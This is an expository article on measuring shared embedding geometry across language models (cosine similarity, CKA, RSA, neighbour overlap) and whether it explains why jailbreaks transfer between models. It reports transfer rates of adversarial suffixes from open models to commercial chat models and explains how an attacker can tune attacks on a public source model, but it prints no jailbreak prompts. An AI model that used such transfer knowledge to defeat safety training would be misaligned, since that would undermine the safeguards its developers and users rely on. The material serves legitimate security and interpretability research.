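# Shared embedding geometry across language models, and whether it explains the transfer of attacks

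## What it means for models to share geometry and for attacks to transfer

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by calculating with vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers who compare models trained separately, with different designs and partly different data, often find that the models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Security researchers have also found that an input that makes one model misbehave will often make another misbehave, even when the attacker had no access to the second model. Attacks may transfer because the models are similar internally. Testing that idea requires a precise definition of similarity and an agreed way of counting successful attacks, because the result depends on both.

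### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding. This embedding does not depend on context, so "bank" has the same one in a sentence about rivers as in one about interest rates. A stack of layers then adds context. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer updates the vector at every position using that vector and the vectors at all earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*). The vectors that come out of each layer are called hidden states, activations or representations.

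A prompt of fifty tokens has fifty hidden states at every layer, so representing the prompt with one of them means choosing a token and a layer. Angell and colleagues use the last token's hidden state, about four fifths of the way through the layers. The last token is a natural choice because only its hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, but choosing a different layer could change how similar two models appear.

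A text-embedding model turns a whole sentence or document into a single vector. Its developers train it to place texts with related meanings close together, which makes it useful for search. Training shapes a chat model's hidden states only through the text the model produces, so it does not directly push related meanings together. Both kinds of vector are called "embeddings", but evidence about one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

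### Four strengths of shared geometry

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes running two models on the same inputs and recording the activations at a chosen layer of each. This produces two tables, each with one row per input and one column per dimension. The tables will almost never match exactly, so researchers have to decide which differences to ignore. The survey lists six groups of changes to the tables that researchers commonly disregard. Four standards cover most of the language model comparisons discussed below.

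Suppose two models each turn a sentence into a vector of two numbers, and both process these three sentences: "The cat is asleep", "The kitten is napping" and "The bank raised its rates". The top row of the table gives the first model's vectors. Each row below gives vectors that the second model might produce while sharing geometry with the first in some sense.

| Case | Cat | Kitten | Bank | What the models have in common |
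|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | |
| Same coordinates | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | Everything |
| Same up to rotation | (0, 4) | (−1, 4) | (−1, 0) | All distances and angles |
| Same up to an invertible linear map | (4, 0) | (4, 10) | (0, 10) | Sums and differences of vectors |
| Same neighbours only | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (9, 0) | Which sentence lies nearest to which |

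Ordinary training does not fix the role of each dimension, so nobody expects separately trained models to share coordinates. Klabunde and colleagues note that most similarity measures treat the order of a network's neurons as arbitrary.

A more realistic standard is that one model's embeddings match the other's after a rotation. A quarter turn changes every number in the table but leaves the triangle of sentences intact. The cat and kitten sentences stay at distance 1, and the cosine similarity of any two sentences (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) stays the same. Researchers usually count mirror images as rotations, and many measures are also unaffected by a uniform change of scale.

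An invertible linear map can stretch and shear as well as rotate, as long as another linear map can undo it. In the example, the second model multiplies the second coordinate by ten. The kitten sentence is then closer to the bank sentence (distance 4) than to the cat sentence (distance 10). Most people would call that a different arrangement, but dividing the second coordinate by ten restores the original one.

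Researchers disagree about whether two representations should count as the same if they differ only by an invertible linear map. One argument that they should, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and others, is that the next layer could undo any such map without changing what the network does. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object that training does not treat all linear maps alike. They also found that image networks trained from different random starting points agree on the directions along which their vectors vary most, so distances between inputs are similar across those networks. A measure that ignores stretching misses this agreement.

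The linear standard is too easy to meet when there are few inputs relative to dimensions. In the toy case, two models can still fail it, because the first model's bank vector equals its kitten vector minus its cat vector, and every linear map must preserve that relation. But if both models had a third dimension, and the three vectors in each pointed in independent directions, some invertible linear map would always carry one set exactly onto the other. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation, so it can't be used to distinguish models. Hidden states in current models often have thousands of dimensions. A claim that two models' hidden states match up to a linear map therefore means little unless the researchers used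 many more inputs than dimensions, or tested the map on inputs not used to fit it.

The neighbour standard compares only which other sentence is closest to each sentence. In the last row of the table, the three sentences lie on a line. No invertible linear map can flatten the first model's triangle into a line, yet every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both models. Models that match up to rotation also match on neighbours, but models that match only up to a linear map may not, as in the kitten example. The four standards therefore cannot be fully ranked from strictest to loosest. Neighbour comparisons also work for models with different numbers of dimensions.

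All of this concerns the inside of a model, whereas functional similarity is agreement between two models' outputs. Suppose the first model outputs the sum of its two coordinates, which gives 4, 5 and 1 for the three sentences. If the stretched model outputs its first coordinate plus a tenth of its second, it also gives 4, 5 and 1, and it would agree with the first model on any other sentence, though its geometry is different. The study of such cases is called *identifiability*, which *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes as characterizing the changes to representations that leave a model's output probabilities unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one generally cannot expect the two kinds of similarity to correlate. If two models differ markedly in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final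 layer alone accounts for the gap. But different representations do not imply different outputs, and a high similarity score at one layer does not guarantee that two models will behave alike.

### Jailbreaks, transfer and success rates

Developers use safety training to make chat models refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak found on one model (the source) transfers if it also works on another (the target). Transfer matters for security because an attacker can work at leisure on a source whose weights are public, then try the jailbreak on a commercial target whose weights are secret.

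Whether an attack works on a model depends on the criterion for success. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) includes such a criterion in its definition of transferability, for instance the verdict of a safety classifier or of human annotators. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the criterion, so it can change a great deal when the criterion changes. Angell and colleagues sample ten responses to each attack, and a second language model judges each response on a scale from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). They call the average of the ten scores the strength of the jailbreak and the highest score its success. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8, so the same attack can look nearly harmless or dangerous depending on the measure. They also found that weaker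 judges often count any response other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even when it contains nothing harmful, which inflates estimates of transfer.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because an attack adds nothing if the target would have answered the plain request anyway. In part of its work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports how much an attack raises a model's harmfulness score above its score without the attack.

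Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between data-space and representation-space attacks. A data-space attack changes the input, such as the wording of a prompt. A representation-space attack changes the model's internal vectors directly, which requires access to them. Ordinary jailbreaks are data-space attacks, so the same prompt can be given to any model that accepts text. Internal vectors have no equivalent shared format, so a change that moves the first toy model's vectors in a meaningful direction may move a rotated model's vectors in a meaningless one.

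### From images to chat models

The study of transfer began with image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it, and that the same altered pictures often caused errors in other networks. To test whether these weak spots were accidents of a particular training run, the researchers split a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Images altered to mislead a network trained on one half caused errors 5.9% of the time in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. With larger alterations, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. These larger alterations caused errors 98% of the time in a network with a different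 design that was trained on the same half as the original. Sharing training data therefore seems to have made transfer much stronger.

Transfer was also stronger in one direction than the other. In another experiment, images made against a network with two hidden layers caused an error rate of 28.9% on a simple linear classifier, whereas images made against the linear classifier caused an error rate of only 2% on the network. Similarity alone can't easily explain this difference, since most similarity scores are the same in both directions, so something about the individual models must matter too. The paper did not try to explain why the attacks transferred. It did mention in passing, citing earlier work, that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation. Shared geometry and the transfer of attacks were therefore both present in the 2013 paper, though nobody had yet connected them.

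A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks behave in a largely linear way, so the direction of a change to an image matters more than the image's exact position in input space, and a broad range of changes can fool a network. They also argued that different models trained on the same task learn similar functions, so the same directions fool them. To test this, they took images that a deep network had mislabelled and showed them to two simpler models. Among the images that each simpler model also mislabelled, a linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a markedly non-linear model did so 54.3% of the time. They did not claim to have explained every shared mistake. Their explanation relies on similarity in what the models compute, not in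 how their hidden vectors are arranged. Later work on language models has tended to explain transfer by similar representations instead, and that explanation needs its own evidence.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that text suffixes found using small open models also worked on commercial chat models of the day. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They suggested that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models they attacked, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. This is an early form of the similarity hypothesis, which is hard to test on existing models because the figures would look much the same if Claude's safety training had simply been harder to defeat.

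### Prediction and cause

Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that separately trained models share geometry, and whether this is true depends on which of the four standards one applies. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis goes further and holds that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The second claim is that similarity predicts transfer, meaning that attacks tend to transfer more readily between models whose representations agree more. The third and strongest claim is that similarity causes transfer.

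If similarity between models predicted which attacks transfer, it would be useful even if it didn't cause the transfer. A developer who knew which public models most resembled its own could test attacks from those models first. But a correlation wouldn't show that similarity causes transfer, because both could have a shared cause. Models from one family often share training data, a tokenizer and a recipe for safety training. They would then have similar hidden states and the same gaps in their refusals, and attacks could transfer because of these shared gaps even if the similar hidden states had no effect.

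To support the causal claim, an experimenter would have to change how similar two models are, hold everything else fixed, and see whether transfer changes. The factors to hold fixed include the target model, how readily the source model refuses, its general ability, how the attacker searches for jailbreaks, and, most importantly, the outputs of both models. The evidence would be stronger if transfer fell when similarity fell, but did not change after an equal amount of training that left similarity the same.

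In the toy models, stretching the second model's vectors and adjusting its final step changed which vectors were neighbours without changing any output. Gupta and colleagues use the general form of this construction to prove that data-space attacks transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function, whatever invertible linear map relates their representations. A text jailbreak can therefore transfer without a match in coordinates, distances or neighbours. Such a match might still matter among models as developers train them, but internal similarity and similar behaviour may well arise together in those models, so an experiment would have to separate their effects.

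Angell and colleagues trained source models to imitate a target model's answers to harmless requests, which increased both similarity and transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later conference version of the work, states in its abstract that increasing similarity in this way "causally increases transfer". Because the training was an intervention, it provides better evidence than a comparison of existing models. But imitation changes a model's outputs as well as its hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show which change increased transfer.

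## Cosine similarity and what distorts it

Cosine similarity is the most familiar measure of how alike two vectors are. It is easy to misread within a single language model, and it means very little between two separately trained models until someone aligns their coordinates.

### The formula and the effect of an offset

For two vectors u and v with d dimensions,

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

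The top of the fraction is the dot product, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of u's squared coordinates. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the toy model, the cat and kitten sentences, at (4, 0) and (4, 1), have a cosine of 0.97, while the kitten and bank sentences, at (4, 1) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0.24.

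Cosine measures angles from the origin, so an offset that all the vectors share can hide their differences. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of −1. Any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 after their own mean is subtracted, so in practice researchers take the mean over a large sample of inputs.

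### Anisotropy

The vectors in language models usually share an offset. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled random words from different sentences and averaged the cosines between their hidden states. Vectors spread evenly in all directions would average 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. This crowding around a common direction is called anisotropy, and it changes what a high cosine means. Ethayarajh points out that if random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average.

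Newer models show the same crowding to different degrees. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines between unrelated questions, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) gives averages for models trained on code.

| Model | Average cosine of unrelated pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 2 to 8 | about 0.6 | Ethayarajh |
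| GPT-2, last layer | close to 1 | Ethayarajh |
| CodeLlama, least crowded layer | 0.74 | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |
| StarEncoder, least crowded layer | 0.94 | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.79 | *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* |
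| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.98 | *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* |

A cosine of 0.9 between two questions would therefore suggest some relation in Aya-Expanse, but in Qwen3 it would be well below the average for unrelated questions.

Researchers disagree about the cause of anisotropy. Earlier work attributed it to rare tokens, because training keeps pushing their vectors in one direction. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that models that read characters or bytes were also anisotropic, some more so than word-based models, although they should be much less so if rare tokens were the only cause. Speech models and several image models were anisotropic too, though two of the image transformers were nearly isotropic. They suggest that self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines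 information from different positions, itself encourages anisotropy. In most of their text models, anisotropy across layers correlated with the length of the mean vector, as expected if the vectors share an offset. In a few models it did not, so subtracting the mean may not always remove the anisotropy.

Anisotropy causes problems for measurement but does not necessarily harm the model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared 21 models. The two families that did best on tasks in other languages after training in English were among the most anisotropic.

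### A few very large dimensions

Because the dot product is a sum over dimensions, one can calculate each dimension's contribution to a cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this for four transformers in *All Bark and No Bite* and found that one to five dimensions often dominated the cosine. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed about 99% of the average cosine between random words. In the final layer, the largest dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

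A dimension with a large constant value pushes all cosines towards 1, but the other dimensions still determine how pairs rank. If the large value varies between inputs, it affects the ranking too. To test which was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dominant dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In XLNet's last layer, after they deleted one dimension, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after deleting one dimension and 23% after deleting three. They also set dimensions to zero one at a time and measured the change in the models' predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine had little effect on predictions, so two inputs can have a high or low cosine because of values that barely affect what the model does.

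Some extreme values do matter to the model, though they reveal little about the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found such values in very few fixed dimensions (two in LLaMA2-7B) and only at particular tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero severely damages performance, but replacing them with their average over many inputs does little harm.

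Their size differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Raw cosines in two such models could differ for this reason alone.

### Words, layers, tokens and templates

The choice of text also affects cosines. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Cosine fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of a word's frequency, so it would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times more common. Length can matter more. In the code models, the average length of each programming language's samples almost completely determined how close that language appeared to English, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96.

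Crowding also varies by layer. In GPT-2 it is worst at the end of the network, but *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that cosines in Llama models jump at the second layer, fall back, stay fairly level through the middle and mostly rise again towards the end. Comparing layer 2 of one model with a middle layer of another would confuse this variation with any real difference between the models.

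Token position can have an even larger effect. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. *APE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for attention keys, the vectors that help determine which earlier tokens a transformer uses. The keys of different first tokens had cosines of nearly 1 in two Llama models and 0.8 to 0.9 in Mistral and Gemma.

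How researchers reduce a text to one vector can matter as much as which model they use. *Lost in State Space* (2026) fed ten unrelated sentences to Mamba, a non-transformer model that keeps a running summary of the text, called its state. The final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all tokens instead gave 0.453.

Chat models add a further complication because developers wrap each user message in a template of fixed text. Angell and colleagues use the last token to represent a prompt, and if the template always ends with the same marker, that token is identical for every prompt. This would likely raise cosines between prompts. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. Removing the templates from fourteen models made the metaphors they wrote about time much more varied, but the experiment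 compared finished texts, not hidden states.

### Rescaling that changes cosines but not predictions

Even after a researcher has dealt with offsets, outliers and the choice of token, the cosines might still be arbitrary if training never determined them. The stretched toy model gives the same outputs as the original, but its cosine between the cat and kitten sentences is 0.37 instead of 0.97, and its cosine between the kitten and bank sentences is 0.93 instead of 0.24.

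Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this can happen in trained models. They studied recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and use the dot product to predict whether the user will like the item. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by ten changes the cosines between items but leaves all the predictions the same.

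Whether training picks out one scaling depends on how it penalizes large numbers. One common method penalizes the product ABᵀ, where A is the table that produces the user vectors and B is the table of item vectors. Rescaling of this kind doesn't change the product, so the method doesn't determine the scaling. Another method penalizes the user vectors and item vectors separately, which determines everything except rotation, and rotation doesn't affect cosines. Under the first method, when there are as many dimensions as items, one allowed scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that different allowed scalings gave very different similarities between items.

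The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because training penalizes different layers in different ways, but they did not test this. A language model's final step is also a dot product, between the last hidden state and a vector for each possible next token, so a similar trade-off is possible in principle. Weight penalties and normalization layers limit it. Even where training produces a single answer, that answer need not track meaning, a question Steck and colleagues leave open.

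*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training that ignores angles. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching a dimension would generally break that constraint, so the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely. Normalizing after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the vectors' directions. The proof misses the case where all coordinates of all items have the same absolute value. Some rescalings then keep every length at 1 but still change the cosines, though this shouldn't happen with many varied items. The reply gives good reason to trust cosines from text-embedding models trained with normalized vectors. It offers less support for cosines between a chat model's hidden states, since next-token training does not compare those states with one another.

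### Comparing vectors from two models

Cosine similarity is undefined between vectors from two models if the vectors have different numbers of dimensions, because the formula pairs each coordinate of one vector with a coordinate of the other. The models Holmström and colleagues compared include some with 1,024 dimensions and some with 5,120.

When two models have the same number of dimensions, the cosine formula gives an answer, but it pairs unrelated coordinates. In the rotated toy model, every vector is turned 90 degrees, so the cosine between a sentence's vectors in the two models is always 0, even though the models have identical geometry.

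In high dimensions, the cosine similarity between vectors from two models with unrelated axes is almost always near zero. Gupta and colleagues show that in d dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a randomly rotated copy has mean 0 and variance 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so roughly 95% of results fall between −0.03 and 0.03. Results would fall in that range for two models with identical geometry but unrelated axes, as well as for two models with nothing in common, so a near-zero cosine does not show that the models' geometries differ.

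A somewhat larger cosine doesn't show agreement either, because cosines between real vectors vary more than those between random ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the vectors that neighbouring layers of a 4,096-dimensional Llama model add to the hidden states of different tokens. Their cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the figure for random vectors. The added vectors cluster in only 500 to 800 dimensions.

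Using more prompts may not help either. If each model's vectors cluster around a single direction, every cosine between the two models will be close to the cosine between their two directions. A thousand prompts will then give roughly the same value, but that consistency is not evidence that the models match. Raw cosines make more sense for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, because those models begin with the same axes.

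One way round the problem is to compute cosines only within each model and then compare the patterns across models, which doesn't require shared axes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that token embeddings often have similar relative orientations in different models. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap also compare models by the relations within each one.

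### Fitting a rotation or a linear map

Alternatively, a researcher can line up the axes first. They run both models on the same n inputs and put the vectors in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. They then find the rotation R that brings XR as close as possible to Y in total squared distance. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best choice is R = UVᵀ. They can instead use ordinary least squares to fit a linear map W, whose entries can be any numbers. This also works when the models have different numbers of dimensions. The researcher then takes the cosine between each row of XR or XW and the matching row of Y.

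Allowing any linear map brings back the problem of too few inputs. Suppose the first model places two inputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second places them at (a, b) and (c, d). The map with rows (a, b) and (c, d) carries the first pair exactly onto the second, whatever those four numbers are. In general, each column of Y gives n equations, one per input, with as many unknowns as the first model has dimensions. These equations always have a solution if the rows of X are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more inputs than dimensions. With 1,000 such prompts and 4,096 dimensions, one could shuffle the second model's vectors so that each belonged to the wrong prompt, refit the map, and still get a cosine of 1 for every prompt.

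Adding inputs only slowly reduces how well a linear map fits by chance. For unrelated random data with d dimensions and n inputs, the map explains about d/n of the variation. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 inputs, it explains about half, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.71. With ten times as many inputs as dimensions, the cosine would still be about 0.32.

A rotation has less freedom because it cannot change distances or angles, but it can overfit too. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two small sets of them have almost the same shape. In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can align 100 random vectors with 100 others of similar length at an average cosine similarity of about 0.99.

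The remedy is to fit the map on some inputs and score it on others. In the two-input example, the map predicts that an input at (1, 1) in the first model will be at (a + c, b + d) in the second. If the models are unrelated, this prediction will usually fail. The held-out inputs should not be near copies of the fitting inputs, or the map may score well on them without generalizing.

Testing on held-out inputs does not remove the effect of anisotropy. If unrelated inputs in the second model have an average cosine of 0.95, a map that sends every input to that model's mean vector will have an average cosine of about 0.97 with the true vectors for held-out inputs, even though it cannot distinguish between them. Both sets of vectors therefore need to be centred before the fit, by subtracting each set's mean over the fitting inputs.

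### Corrections and what they discard

Centring subtracts the mean vector, which removes a shared offset but doesn't rescale high-variance dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity and found that centring improved the match in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

The choice of prompts determines what centring removes. If every prompt is a harmful request, the mean includes whatever harmful requests have in common, and subtracting it could remove the feature that matters for jailbreaks. Subtracting a mean taken over both harmful and harmless prompts preserves the difference between the two groups.

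Standardizing also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. It gave the most consistent improvement in the comparison with human ratings. However, the result depends on the choice of axes, so two models whose embeddings differ only by a rotation may differ in other ways after standardizing.

Whitening avoids this by rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This discards information about which directions varied most, including the agreement on those directions that Kornblith and colleagues found between image networks. If an invertible linear map relates two models' vectors, whitening makes them rotations of each other, so a test for a rotation becomes the looser test for a linear map. Whitening also has the same weakness with small samples, because when there are no more inputs than dimensions, it generally leaves all the inputs equally far apart, whatever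 the model.

Researchers sometimes delete the largest directions instead, or keep only those. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer they examined in Qwen3-8B. At such layers, a simple classifier using only the top directions did no better than chance at identifying a text's language, while one using only the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. A researcher who kept only the top two would have concluded that the model represents all languages alike.

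A random baseline adjusts the cosine score without changing the vectors. Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine of random pairs in the same model and layer. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* also divides by 1 minus that average, which is the largest possible difference from the baseline. On this scale, a raw cosine of 0.985 becomes 0.93 in Aya-Expanse-8B but only 0.28 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The adjustment discards the absolute level of the cosines and leaves any dominant dimensions in place. It also magnifies noise when the baseline is close to 1. For Llama 3.2 1B, the divisor is 0.0041, so an error of 0.001 in the raw cosine shifts the adjusted score by about 0.24.

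A suitable baseline for a fitted map is to pair the inputs at random, refit the map and score it on held-out inputs. This exposes overfitting and leftover offsets. A map can still beat the baseline by matching only prompt length, so the prompts in each random pair should be similar in length.

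## Measures that compare relations between inputs

Researchers can compare how two models arrange inputs relative to one another, without lining up the models' axes. They run both models on the same n inputs and, for each model, build an n × n table of how close each input is to every other. The two tables are the same size even if the models have different numbers of dimensions, and each cell refers to the same pair of inputs in both.

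Rotating a model's vectors does not change the dot products between them. If X holds the vectors, one per row, then XXᵀ is the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs. After a rotation R, the table is (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, because RRᵀ is the identity. These measures also require no fitted map, so they cannot overfit in the way a fitted map does, though some have an inflated baseline of their own.

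Three such measures are common: representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and nearest-neighbour overlap. They can give very different results, even on a set of just four sentences. In the example below, the first coordinate of each embedding encodes the sentence's topic, and the second encodes whether it is a statement or a question.

| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
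|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep. | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Is the cat asleep? | (0, 10) | (0, 11) |
| The bank is open. | (11, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Is the bank open? | (11, 10) | (10, 11) |

Both models place the sentences at the corners of a rectangle that is almost a square. In model A, each sentence's nearest neighbour is the other sentence on the same topic, while in model B it is the other sentence of the same grammatical form.

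### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with one another and with models. The researcher chooses a distance, calculates it for every pair of inputs in each model, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr( d_A(i, j), d_B(i, j) ), over all pairs i < j

The four sentences form six pairs. In model A, the distances are 10 for the two same-topic pairs, 11 for the two same-form pairs and 14.9 for the two pairs that share neither. In model B, the same-topic distances are 11 and the same-form distances are 10, with the rest unchanged. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.92, because the swap is small compared with the gap to 14.9. The Spearman (rank) correlation is only 0.5, because it depends on the order of the distances and not on the size of the gaps. An RSA score therefore means little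 unless the researcher also states the distance measure and the type of correlation.

RSA with Euclidean distances is unaffected by rotation, uniform scaling, or shifting all the vectors by the same amount. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) warn in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that RSA, as researchers often run it, is sensitive to rotation. This is true when the distance is one minus the correlation between two vectors, because calculating the correlation involves subtracting each vector's average coordinate, which a rotation can change. Cosine distance is unaffected by rotation but changes when all the vectors shift by the same amount.

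### Linear CKA

Linear CKA uses dot products. The researcher subtracts each dimension's mean over the inputs, which removes the shared offset behind much of the anisotropy in language models, and calculates the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ from the centred vectors. The score is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / ( √(Σ K_ij²) · √(Σ L_ij²) )

where each sum runs over all cells. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

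In the example, the first row of model A's table is 55.25, 5.25, −5.25, −55.25, and the first row of model B's is 55.25, −5.25, 5.25, −55.25. The products of matching cells sum to 6,050, and the squares in each row sum to 6,160.25. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so CKA is 6,050 / 6,160.25, or 0.98, although every sentence has a different nearest neighbour in the two models. The cells that determine the nearest neighbour are 5.25 and −5.25, which are too small beside the others to affect CKA much. A CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee identical neighbours, because the tables would have to be proportional, but a CKA of 0.98 does not guarantee that any neighbours match.

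Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components, the directions along which a model's vectors vary most. Each pair of components, one from each model, is weighted by the product of their variances. If one component has ten times the standard deviation of another in both models, it has 100 times the variance in each and so 10,000 times the weight in CKA's numerator. Near the output of the image networks they compared, the part shared by the two tables had about ten dimensions, and the networks had learned to tell apart ten classes.

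The case for CKA rests partly on a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten image networks of the same design and checked whether each layer's highest-scoring match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for canonical correlation methods, most of which are invariant to invertible linear maps. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and linear CKA was not the best.

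A variant called RBF CKA replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance. With a narrow width, it counts only close pairs, so it depends more on which inputs the researcher chooses. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable on samples of 10,000 images, while the narrow variant varied slightly more even with 30,000.

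### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The third measure keeps only the k inputs closest to each input. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in the two models, the shared fraction is

s = (1 / nk) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Angell and colleagues use a different version. They treat each model's neighbour relations as a graph, with an arrow from each input to each of its k neighbours, and divide the number of arrows in both graphs by the number in at least one. This ratio is the intersection over union, J. Each graph has nk arrows, of which s·nk are shared, so the union has (2 − s)·nk. Therefore

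J = s / (2 − s) and s = 2J / (1 + J)

A J of 0.5 means that the models share two thirds of their neighbours, and a J of 0.2 means that they share one third, so reading J as the shared fraction would understate the agreement. This conversion is exact when the researcher pools all the arrows, as Angell and colleagues do, but only approximate when J is an average of ratios calculated separately for each input.

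If the models are unrelated, each neighbour of an input in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being its neighbour in the other. With 10,000 inputs and k = 100, the settings Angell and colleagues chose, the expected shared fraction is 1% and the expected J is about 0.005. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this baseline in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and point out that it does not depend on the number of dimensions.

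The choice of k can reverse the result. In the four-sentence example, the shared fraction is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, because the two closest sentences are the same in both models and only their order differs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models are guaranteed to agree on an input's k nearest neighbours if the gap between the input's kth and (k+1)th distances in one model is more than twice the largest difference between the models' distances from that input. In the example, the gap for k = 1 is 1 and the largest difference is also 1, so the condition fails.

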